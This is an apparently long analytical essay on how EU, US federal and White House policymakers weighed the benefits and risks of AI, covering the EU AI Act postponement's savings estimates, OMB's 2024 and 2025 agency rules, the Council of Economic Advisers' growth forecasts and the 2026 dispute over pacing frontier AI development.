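| Measure | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ending companies' duty to ensure AI literacy | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75m |
| Postponing the high-risk duties | 34% × (€100–500m + €100m) | €68–204m |
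| Moving some supervision to the EU's AI Office | 62 fewer staff × €60,000 | €3.7m |
| Simpler paperwork for mid-sized companies | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5m |
| Ending registration for systems exempt from the high-risk rules | 1,485 companies × €100 | €0.15m |

More than half of the total savings come from the AI literacy duty, which required companies to ensure their staff understood the AI they used. Parliament and the Council had added it during the negotiations, so the 2021 assessment did not cover it. Officials thought the duty might cost each company up to €1,000 extra, and used the full €1,000 in the calculation. They did not estimate what people would lose without the duty. They said it was not achieving its aim, and that companies train their staff without being told to. If so, people would lose little, but companies would also save less than estimated.

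The saving from postponing the high-risk duties depends on officials' estimate that costs would rise by 34% if companies had to comply without standards. They took this figure from a survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary pledge to prepare early for the Act. Of those who answered, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% by 50–80%, and 27% by 20–50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure. The average is 34% only if the highest group is counted as 80%, the other two groups as the midpoints of their ranges, and those who gave no figure as zero.

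Without that last assumption, the average would be 57%, and the saving would rise to between €113 million and €340 million. The evidence is weak either way. All the percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, so as few as 15 companies may have answered the question, and companies that want a rule postponed have a reason to overstate its cost.

The baseline of €100 million to €500 million also comes from the 2021 assessment, where it was a maximum. Using a maximum was cautious in 2021, when the Commission was arguing for regulation, because it made the rules look as expensive as they could be. In a calculation of savings, it makes the relief look as large as possible. The Commission also listed the saving as recurring every year, although it can last only as long as the delay.

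These sums are a small part of a larger package on data, cybersecurity and AI. In the staff working document, officials expected the package to save businesses "at least" €5 billion by 2029. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), published the same day, gave the figure as "up to" €5 billion.

### Sixteen months without the rules

The Commission admitted that postponement could delay the Act's benefits for fundamental rights. It weighed this against the risk that, without standards, companies would find the rules extremely costly or impossible to apply, which would restrict their freedom to conduct a business. It concluded that the delay "appears proportionate". Although it had said in 2021 that equal treatment prevails over lost economic activity, it was now willing to delay equal treatment because of the cost.

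Officials expected safety to stay the same because the amendments did not change which systems the Act covers or what it requires of them. This does not follow, since the duties for stand-alone systems now start sixteen months later and cannot prevent accidents until they apply. Officials had accepted the same argument about rights and gave no reason for treating safety differently.

The officials' best argument was that, without a delay, the law would have applied in August 2026 without standards and, in some countries, without an authority to enforce it. Some suppliers would have complied badly, and others might have withdrawn useful products. People would therefore have lost less protection through the delay than the 2021 assessment would suggest. The difference depends on how many suppliers would have managed to comply, which officials did not estimate.

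### Why there was no impact assessment

The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment of the amendments because it considered them "technical in nature". *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, contrasts this with the Commission's own guidance, which requires an assessment when a proposal is likely to have a major impact, and whenever the Commission has a choice between policy options.

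The Commission had a choice about when the duties would start. It proposed to link the start to when standards became available, with a final deadline. One technology industry group wanted fixed dates, telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were ready, and campaigners wanted no delay. Each option would have saved companies a different amount and reduced protection to a different degree. An impact assessment would have compared the options, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board would have reviewed that assessment.

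The Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, called the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and argued that negative effects could outweigh the savings. It also thought that the lack of a comprehensive assessment left the proposals open to legal challenge. Niestadt reports that the European consumer organisation BEUC said the proposals went far beyond targeted changes. The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim but opposed the changes to literacy and registration requirements. *A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for a parliamentary committee, separates administrative simplification from "more substantive recalibration of safeguards", a distinction that is obscured when the changes are described as "technical".

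The Commission answered in the staff working document that it had adjusted the rules without changing their objectives or lowering the standard of protection. It had also consulted widely, receiving 512 responses to its call for evidence on the package, although Niestadt describes the consultations as quite brief. The Commission's answer is convincing for changes such as a simpler form or a single application procedure. It is less convincing for the delay, which doesn't change the eventual standard of protection but leaves people less protected until the duties start.

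Some critics thought the Commission had done too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said they only gained time for a law that still demanded too much of high-risk AI. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported complaints from industry that deregulation was too slow and from digital-rights groups that it went too far. An estimate of the harm the duties prevent would have helped test both complaints.

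### What the two decisions imply together

In 2021 the Commission counted avoided harm as a benefit, and in 2025 it counted the delay in avoiding that harm as a drawback, but it quantified neither. As in the British case, its decisions still limit what the values could have been.

Let C be the yearly cost to suppliers of the high-risk duties once standards exist, which the Commission put at €200 million to €600 million. Let H be the yearly value of everything the duties achieve, including the harm they prevent. If the Commission thought in 2021 that the duties were worth having, H was at least C. Without standards, the duties would cost 1.34 × C. A year's delay saves suppliers that sum and costs everyone else H, so it is worthwhile only if H is at most 1.34 × C. Both decisions make sense on these figures only if

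C ≤ H ≤ 1.34 × C

The duties would have to be worth between €200 million and €268 million a year under the lower cost estimate, or between €600 million and €804 million under the higher one. Both ranges are narrow, although the Commission had said that the duties' value was impossible to calculate.

The delay would be worthwhile for a wider range of H if the duties would have worked badly without standards. If they had delivered only half of their benefits in that period, the delay would be worthwhile for any H up to 2.68 × C, or about €1.6 billion a year with the higher cost estimate. The case for postponement therefore depends mainly on how much protection the Act could have given from August 2026 without standards, and much less on the €68 million to €204 million that the Commission calculated.

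## The test for American federal agencies that use AI

In March 2024 the White House budget office, OMB, told federal agencies not to use an AI tool that could seriously affect people's rights or safety unless they concluded that its benefits outweighed its risks. British and EU officials had never made that finding in their impact assessments. OMB replaced the instruction a year later, and an official now signs to accept the risk instead.

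### The 2024 rule

OMB's 2024 memorandum M-24-10 applied to AI whose output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action affecting rights or safety. An agency first had to write an impact assessment stating what the tool was for and what good it would do, if possible with a measure such as lower costs, shorter waits or less risk to life. If it could not measure the benefit, it had to explain why the outcome would be positive and why AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It also had to describe how the tool could fail and whom it would affect most. OMB wrote that when the expected benefits "do not meaningfully outweigh the risks", "agencies should not use the AI".

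Agencies then had to test the tool in conditions close to actual use. The results should show that the tool would deliver its benefits and that the agency had sufficiently reduced the risks, "or else the agency should not use the AI". Finally, someone in the agency who had not helped develop the tool had to review the documents and make sure that "its expected benefits outweigh its potential risks".

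OMB's two statements of the standard differ slightly. In the passage on impact assessments, the benefits should "meaningfully" outweigh the risks, which seems to exclude a tool whose benefits are only slightly greater than its risks. In the passage on independent review, OMB omitted "meaningfully" but wrote "must" instead of "should". A tool with a very small net benefit could therefore fail the advisory standard and pass the mandatory one. OMB also did not say how to compare unlike things, such as an hour of staff time and a wrongly refused benefits claim.

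Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply with the rule, but BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* reports that OMB granted year-long extensions for 206 uses after agencies cited difficulties with independent evaluations and impact assessments. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reports that the first inventory for that year listed 227 uses that affected rights or safety. Even by a later count of 351, more than half had extensions. OMB replaced the memorandum before the extensions ran out, so the full test probably never took effect for most of the tools it covered.

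### What the 2025 memorandum kept and changed

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, merged the rights and safety categories into a single category called "high-impact" AI. It kept most of the steps in the 2024 process but changed how it ends.

| Step | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | Measured where feasible; otherwise, reasons why AI suits the task better than alternatives | Measured or described, and compared with the agency's existing process |
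| Risks | Possible failures and the people most affected | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, including the effects of not using the AI |
| Money | Cost savings as one possible measure of benefit | Direct costs and any expected savings |
| Testing | Should show that benefits will arrive and risks are low enough | Should reflect expected real-world outcomes, with plans to reduce risks |
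| Independent review | Confirms that benefits outweigh risks | Identifies concerns or gaps |
| Decision | No use unless benefits outweigh risks | An official signs to accept the risk |

Some of the changes improve the assessment. Caseworkers and doctors also make mistakes, so an agency can't judge an AI tool fairly without looking at the process it would replace. But OMB no longer told agencies what to conclude from the comparison. An agency could complete every step, find that the expected harm exceeded the benefit, and still have an official accept the risk. An agency must stop using a tool if it can't properly reduce the risks, but this duty applies regardless of the tool's benefits.

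OMB also no longer requires agencies to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them or, where practicable, to let them choose a human instead. Agencies must still offer human review and appeals when appropriate.

### Waivers, pilots and other exemptions

Under both memorandums, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular tool if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and cannot delegate the decision.

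An agency can also determine that the requirements don't apply to a tool. OMB lists purposes that it presumes to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, screening job applicants and identifying criminal suspects, but an agency may decide that its tool is not a principal basis for any decision. In 2024 only the chief AI officer could make this determination, after a documented risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days. Since 2025 another official has been able to do so by writing to the chief AI officer, who passes the determination to OMB on request.

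The 2025 memorandum added an exemption for pilots of "limited scale and duration" that the chief AI officer has certified. Agencies should still apply the safeguards to a pilot where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. In 2024 OMB encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing, but exempted only controlled tests and evaluations of products an agency was considering buying.

Neither memorandum covers AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the risk requirements. The public inventories also leave out the Department of Defense. The test therefore does not apply to some of the government's most dangerous uses of AI.

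### What agencies reported

For 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, of which 445 (12.3%) were high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). In 2024, 351 uses (16.5%) fell into that year's high-risk categories. Of the uses that Brookings could match across the two years, 175 kept their high-risk label and 32 lost it. For more than half of those 32, the agency explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

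Agencies determined that another 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She thought it would be easier to ask whether AI plays any part in the decision.

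The share of AI uses classified as high-impact varies widely between agencies. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' count based on OMB's data, lists 215 of 367 uses as high-impact at the Department of Veterans Affairs and 2 of 447 at the Department of Health and Human Services. Part of the gap may be because Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, while Health and Human Services does much more research and administration.

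Of the 445 high-impact uses, 37 had a completed impact assessment, 37 had an independent review and 16 had an established appeal process. Agencies gave no information on these safeguards for about 71% of the uses. They may have done some of the work without reporting it, and many of the tools were not yet in operation. But Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact tools already in use also lacked some of the required information.

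Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to carry out the required practices or stop using the tools. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that Veterans Affairs completed the inventory fields for 90 tools and withdrew four. The Department of Energy relabelled two Microsoft assistants as not high-impact, which exempted them from the practices. NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, although its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

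Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop describes one that excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the Department of Energy had classed the tool as not high-impact. An agency has little reason to request a waiver if it can class the tool as not high-impact instead.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS had filled in most of the missing information. But its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had moved a licence-plate reader back to pilot status ten months after the tool went into operation, and had deleted the entries on its safeguards. ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to abscond. DHS did not say whether the new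 requirements had led to that decision.

In August the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. It reasoned that an official who independently reviews the AI's work and adopts it gives the decision "its own justification", according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that summaries and recommendations about a candidate would probably strongly influence who gets the job. The advice is defensible if officials examine each application themselves, but an official who reads only the applications that the AI ranked highest has not independently reviewed the rejections.

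### One face-recognition app under both rules

ICE officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street from their faces, fingerprints or documents. The app sends the images to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose AI looks for matches in government records. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025 classed the app as high-impact and gave its starting date as 20 May 2025. The inventory listed greater "speed and efficiency" as the expected benefit but gave no measurement of it. Testing, the impact assessment and independent review were all "in-progress", and ICE had not yet identified the potential impacts.

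The 2024 memorandum had already lapsed when ICE introduced the app. If it had still applied, ICE would have needed to estimate the time saved or explain why face recognition was better than other ways of checking identity. It would also have had to examine what happens after a false match and test the app in the conditions officers work in, even though CBP runs the AI. With no measured benefit and no list of harms, a reviewer would have had nothing to compare, and ICE could not have started using the app without a waiver.

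Under the 2025 memorandum, ICE needed much the same evidence, plus a cost analysis and a signature. OMB required agencies to complete the impact assessment before deployment but gave them until April 2026 to document that they had followed the required practices. ICE used the app for months while the assessment was unfinished.

Suppose the app saves ten minutes on each of 100,000 identifications, and an officer's time costs $60 an hour. The time saved is worth $1 million. If one identification in 10,000 leads officers to detain the wrong person, that makes ten wrongful detentions. On these invented figures, the benefits outweigh the harm only if a wrongful detention counts for less than $100,000. A reviewer in 2024 would have had to decide whether it did, with no guidance from OMB on the value, whereas the 2025 rule lets an official with the same figures sign without making that decision.

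### Whether a signature is a weaker test

The 2024 rule could stop an agency from using a tool. If the agency learned that a tool harmed ten times as many people as it had thought, its reviewer would have had to consider whether the benefits still outweighed the risks. Under the 2025 rule, the agency can record the higher figure and an official can accept it, because OMB set no maximum level of risk. The independent reviewer can criticise the assessment but cannot block the tool. OMB also wants officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to accept risks and does not require them to be independent of the project, so the official who accepts a risk may be the person who wanted the tool.

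One argument for the signature is that a test comparing things with no common scale is easy to pass. If a reviewer had written that faster identification outweighed the risk of wrongful detention, nobody could have used the memorandum to show that this was wrong. The reviewer also worked for the agency that wanted the tool. A signature at least makes one person answerable, and that person must receive the reviewer's comments, so they can't easily plead ignorance later. It is also more candid to present the decision as a choice to run a risk than as the result of a calculation that nobody made.

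The 2024 rule was still stricter, because an official who openly judged that a tool would do more harm than good could not have approved it. It is hard to tell how often that would have mattered, because neither memorandum requires agencies to publish their impact assessments. Outsiders therefore can't see how reviewers weighed benefits against risks or how serious the accepted risks were. OMB could have combined the two rules by asking the official to sign a statement that the benefits outweigh the risks and to give the value placed on the main harm.

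### Risks that arise across many systems

Approving each AI tool separately fails when the harm from one tool depends on what the others are doing. If the tools' effects added up, the method would work, because a hundred tools that each do more good than harm would do more good than harm together.

Suppose ten agencies process claims with the same AI model, and each gains $50,000 a year from it. There is a 1% chance each year that a flaw in the model stops the work. If the work stopped at only one agency, that agency could borrow staff from the others and would lose only $1 million. Each agency's reviewer assumes this case, so they count an expected loss of $10,000 a year and find a net benefit of $40,000. But the flaw would hit all ten agencies at once, leaving no staff to borrow, and the total damage would be $100 million. The expected loss is then $1 million a year against combined benefits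 of $500,000, so the agencies together would be better off without the model, even though all ten reviews found a net benefit.

Federal agencies share models. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said at a FedScoop conference that more than three quarters of the large agencies had reported giving at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. OMB encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. This reduces paperwork, but it does not require anyone to consider what would happen if those uses failed together.

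Harm can also pass from one system to another. ICE's entry for Mobile Fortify refers readers to CBP for details of the AI, and Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reports that identity matches feed into wider vetting and risk assessments. A false match could therefore affect someone's later travel or admission to the country. The inventory doesn't describe the whole chain, so a reviewer of the app might count only the minutes a person loses in the street, while a reviewer of the vetting system assumes the identity is correct.

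Agencies use OMB's definition of risks from the use of AI, which covers those that affect the outcome of a decision or action. OMB notes that this "does not include all risks associated with AI". Agencies do have to examine tools that handle dangerous biological agents or run critical infrastructure. But if an agency buys a chatbot to summarise letters, its assessment does not have to cover the chance that criminals steal the underlying model, or that the developer loses control of a more powerful model that government contracts helped to pay for.

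An existing body, the Chief AI Officer Council, could look across agencies. OMB chairs the council, which brings together the officials responsible for AI at the large agencies. OMB asked it to coordinate the use of AI and share templates, technical resources and examples, but did not ask it to assess the combined risk of the tools its members approve.

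## The White House's economic case for faster AI development

OMB's rules cover the AI that federal agencies use. Other White House officials have argued that the whole country should develop AI faster, mainly to grow the economy and compete with China. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published by the president's Council of Economic Advisers in January 2026, presents the economists' case. It collects forecasts in which AI raises gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, by 1% to more than 45%. The paper does not estimate the cost of any harm from AI, and it leaves out the kind of AI that the leading companies are trying to build.

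### Nine forecasts of growth

The paper's title refers to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries grew much richer than the rest of the world. The economists asked whether AI might cause a second divergence, and listed nine studies of AI's effect on GDP.

| Study | Who produced it | Effect on GDP | Period | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Economist at MIT | 0.9–1.6% | 10 years | US |
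| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | Research group at the University of Pennsylvania | 1.5% | 10 years | US |
| Oxford Economics, 2024 | Forecasting company | 1.8–4% | 8 years | US |
| McKinsey, 2023 | Consultancy | 2.4–4.1% | Long run | World |
| Alonso and colleagues, 2022 | Economists at the International Monetary Fund | 4.7–19.5% | Long run | US |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Bank | 7% | 10 years | World |
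| PricewaterhouseCoopers, 2025 | Accounting and consulting firm | 1–15% | 10 years | World |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, 2024 | Working paper from the Bank for International Settlements | 20–45% | 10 years | US |
| Hanson, 2001 | Economist at George Mason University | At least 45% a year | None given | World |

The economists acknowledge in a note that Hanson's figure is a yearly growth rate, while the others are one-off increases in the size of the economy. An economy that grows by 45% a year is about 41 times as large after ten years. The highest forecast by Aldasoro and colleagues is a one-off increase of 45%.

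Much of the difference among the other forecasts comes from their assumptions about how much work AI will affect and how much it will save. Economists can estimate the productivity gain by multiplying the share of work affected by the average saving on that work. If AI affects 5% of work and makes it 20% cheaper, productivity rises by about 1%. If it affects half of work and makes it 40% cheaper, productivity rises by about 20%. Nobody can measure either number ten years ahead. Aldasoro and colleagues get their high figures by assuming that AI affects every sector at least somewhat. Alonso and colleagues get a high figure for the United States if AI mainly replaces unskilled workers, and a lower one if it mainly replaces skilled workers.

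Hanson's forecast is so much higher because he considered machines that can do everything people do. In the other studies, people still do part of the work, and that part limits growth. If AI does nine tenths of a job instantly, a person still needs a tenth of the original time for the rest, so output per worker can rise at most tenfold. If AI does the whole job, a company can expand just by buying more machines and use the income from them to buy still more, so a shortage of workers no longer limits growth.

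The economists thought that recent spending seemed to rule out the lowest forecasts, because AI investment added to GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. But building a data centre raises GDP even if it never makes anyone more productive, so a low forecast could still be right if the investment later disappoints. The gains may also take longer than ten years. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* quotes Tara Sinclair, an economist at George Washington University, who expects AI to take 20 or 30 years to become transformative because people must first create new businesses around it.

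### What a year's delay would cost

All nine forecasts compare a future with AI to one without it. The White House wants AI to arrive sooner, but the forecasts don't measure the benefit of that, which is usually smaller than the benefit of having AI at all.

If AI adds 7% to GDP in equal steps over ten years and nothing after that, starting a year late lowers GDP by 0.7% in each of those ten years, after which it catches up. The total loss is 7% of one year's GDP, or about $2.1 trillion for an economy of $30 trillion. With Penn Wharton's 1.5%, the loss is $450 billion. These sums are large enough that slowing AI down requires a good reason. To decide whether there is one, officials would have to compare the loss with the harm that a slower pace would prevent, which the economists did not estimate.

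White House economists expect the administration's cuts to regulation to add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for two decades, making the economy 6% to 17% larger by 2045 than it would otherwise be. This estimate covers all kinds of rules, with no separate figure for rules on AI. The economists also cited studies which found that regulation raises prices, discourages start-ups and increases poverty. They did not discuss the protection people lose when a rule is removed, which British and EU officials described in words but not in figures.

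### Setting AGI aside

The Council of Economic Advisers noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aim to create AGI or superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than people. But it considered the implications of AGI "generally outside the scope of our current analysis". The economists explained that AI able to do every human task would bring "absolutely explosive growth" and a very different world, and that they wanted to focus on what they could measure.

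Leaving out AGI is reasonable in a paper that tracks investment and sales, but it makes the paper a poor basis for judging whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, because it excludes the largest benefits and the largest harms. Suppose that companies have a 10% chance of building AGI within ten years. Without AGI, GDP rises by 7%. With it, GDP triples if things go well and falls to zero if they go badly. The 90% chance of no AGI contributes 6.3 percentage points to the expected change in GDP. The 10% chance of AGI adds 20 points if AGI is sure to go well, or subtracts 10 if it is sure to go badly. The expected change could therefore be anywhere from a 3.7% loss to a 26.3% gain, and studying ordinary AI more closely would not narrow that range. GDP also understates the harm of extinction, which some growth models include explicitly.

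The economists applied the exclusion unevenly. Their table includes Hanson's forecast of the benefits of AGI, which he treats as AI that can do all human tasks, but no estimate of AGI's harms.

Policy cannot easily separate the two kinds of AI either. Faster permits for data centres help both companies building customer service tools and companies trying to build AGI. The economists themselves reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete had doubled every seven months for six years, and concluded that future AI "will likely be very different from the AI of today".

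### Jobs

The economists discussed only one possible harm at length, unemployment, and found the evidence mixed. One study shows falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as coding and customer service, while others find no link between exposure and unemployment, which was 4.4% in December 2025.

The economists' main reason for optimism was Jevons' paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient engines increased the demand for coal. AI could likewise increase the demand for workers if it makes them more productive, if prices then fall, and if customers buy enough extra. The last condition is demanding, because if AI doubles what each worker produces, employers need more staff only if customers buy more than twice as much. If customers buy 50% more, employers need only three quarters of their former staff. The economists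 cited radiologists as an encouraging example, since employment in the profession is historically high despite predictions that AI would replace them.

They also pointed out that farming fell from 43% of American employment in 1860 to 1.2% in 2015 while new occupations appeared. But they acknowledged that AI could break this pattern if it began to work as independently as people do. That is close to a description of AGI, so their reassurance about jobs depends partly on having excluded AGI. Susan Aaronson of George Washington University told Nextgov/FCW that policymakers had not yet reckoned with how AI might reduce manufacturing jobs or strain social security.

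The economists did not discuss misuse, accidents or loss of control.

### The AI Action Plan

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House's strategy, promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", with new drugs, materials and ways to harness energy, but gives no figures. It says AI will complement Americans' work, not replace it, yet it also proposes rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI.

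America's AI Action Plan warns that the most powerful models may soon pose new national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It asks the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test frontier models for these risks in partnership with developers, but does not say what result would justify delaying a model. It also proposes a centre for sharing information about cyber threats, and expects operators of power grids and other infrastructure to stay ahead of attackers by adopting AI defences.

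The AI Action Plan's firmest safety measure would require institutions that receive federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The government would enforce this requirement instead of relying on promises, but laboratories without federal funding would not be covered. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* distinguishes chatbots, which could help more people make a known pathogen, from specialised biological models, which could help someone create a new and deadlier one. Screening that compares orders with known pathogens would probably be less effective against a new one.

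America's AI Action Plan never compares AI's risks with its benefits. It comes closest in the passage on biosecurity, which says that AI has "nearly limitless potential in biology" but could also give malicious people new ways to make pathogens. The plan then recommends screening, without assessing how much danger would remain. The passage encouraging developers to release models that anyone can download and modify lists benefits for start-ups, researchers and American influence, but no risks. The plan also says that experts often can't explain why a model produces a particular output. It recommends research on this mainly because unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

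Under the plan, greater danger would call for more testing and screening but not for slower AI development, because officials justified speed separately, by the need to win a race.

### The argument from competition

The administration argues that the United States should develop AI quickly because a rival will build advanced AI regardless, falling behind would be worse than the dangers of going fast, and safety rules would slow the country down.

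There is good evidence that China will keep building. The White House economists cited an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending on AI in 2025. Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) reports that some Chinese models match or surpass Western ones on certain reasoning tasks. According to Moriarty's *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026), Sacks said in June 2026 that the American lead was six to nine months.

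But how fast China develops AI depends partly on the United States. The economists reported that Chinese developers train almost all their models on American hardware, and that the United States had about 74% of the world's computing capacity for AI, although the dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the total. The Action Plan called for stricter controls on chip exports, which make sense only if the United States can slow China down. Chinese developers who learn from American models might also progress more slowly if American developers slowed down.

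China might agree to some limits. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that China is pursuing its own governance of AI, though she thinks global cooperation is unlikely before a major incident. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts even China's leader, Xi Jinping, with Trump, who wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Both articles give reason to find out whether China would accept a joint slowdown before assuming it would refuse, though neither proves that it would accept.

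The claim that falling behind would be worse is the least supported. In the Action Plan, officials wrote that the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. That is a reason to want to lead, but a decision about speed also needs the other side of the comparison. Let f be the amount by which slowing down raises the chance of falling behind, and F the harm of falling behind. Let c be the amount by which slowing down lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and K the harm of the catastrophe. Leaving aside other costs and benefits, going fast is better only if

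f × F > c × K

If slowing down raised the chance of Chinese leadership by 20 percentage points and lowered the chance of catastrophe by one point, going fast would be better only if the catastrophe were less than 20 times as bad as Chinese leadership. That comparison would be hard to defend if the catastrophe were human extinction. Officials did not state how much slowing down would change either probability or how bad they considered either outcome.

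The best reply from supporters of faster development is that slowing down might not reduce the risk of catastrophe and could even increase it. If a less careful China took the lead, it might cause the catastrophe itself, and the United States would have given up its lead for nothing. This is a serious objection to the United States slowing down alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that binds both countries, provided each can check that the other is complying.

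Whether a safety rule slows the leader depends on the rule. A company can report an incident in a few hours but could wait months for a licence. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the president's AI task force, warned that fixed rules would soon be out of date and have unintended consequences. David Sacks mocked Dario Amodei's proposals as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Some rules, such as a requirement to guard models against theft, protect a lead.

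The administration has accepted some delay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Washington intervened twice within five weeks in summer 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models. Sacks objected that restricting access risked undercutting the president's strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The officials who imposed the restrictions must have thought a security risk can sometimes outweigh the value of speed, but they have not said how large the risk must be.

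### The dispute over pacing

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wanted the government's help because every company might be safer if all of them slowed down, but a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to the rest (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

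In September Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. Two days later Trump answered that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return. He wanted product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline developers (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks also said that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

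Sacks's advice to the companies conflicts with his argument about China. He says that the United States cannot risk slowing down while China continues, but a company faces the same risk from its competitors. The company's problem is easier to solve, because Congress can regulate every American developer but not China.

Amodei made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, but opposed a general pause. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If China did not wait, and the wait delayed American progress by its full length, the United States would lose between about a fifth and a half of the lead that Sacks described. Several successive waits could eliminate the lead.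 The loss would be smaller if companies could continue other work during the wait, or if China learned less from them.

Axios reported in December that Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. The concern is reasonable, since Anthropic could afford approval procedures more easily than a start-up. But a company can profit from a rule that is also needed, so Anthropic's motives do not show how dangerous its models are. Congress could limit this advantage by applying the rules only to the most powerful models.

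The administration has taken some steps on AI since September, but not towards legislation. In late September the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" and announced an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The president's new task force has 120 days to do its work and told developers in October to report incidents. The Commerce Department already runs voluntary reviews, which Curi says have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Kupor told Curi that the administration must take public concerns seriously, but also that "we need to win".

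On 3 December, the heads of the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. They also set dates in January for control standards and reviews by their boards (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

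The accord is nonbinding, so it would not oblige a company to hold back a model that its auditor found dangerous. Kupor and other officials expect securities law to pressure companies once auditors report to the companies' boards. That law mainly protects investors from being misled, but most people a dangerous model could harm own no shares in the company that made it.

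## The declarations of the AI summits, 2023 to 2026

Governments have also made nonbinding promises about AI to one another. Between 2023 and 2026 they held four AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and published joint texts on AI's benefits and risks at each one. At Bletchley they warned of catastrophic harm, but in New Delhi, where three times as many countries signed, they did not use the word "risk". They never stated that the benefits outweigh the risks, although most of what they agreed to makes sense only if good management can make AI worth having.

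### What governments signed

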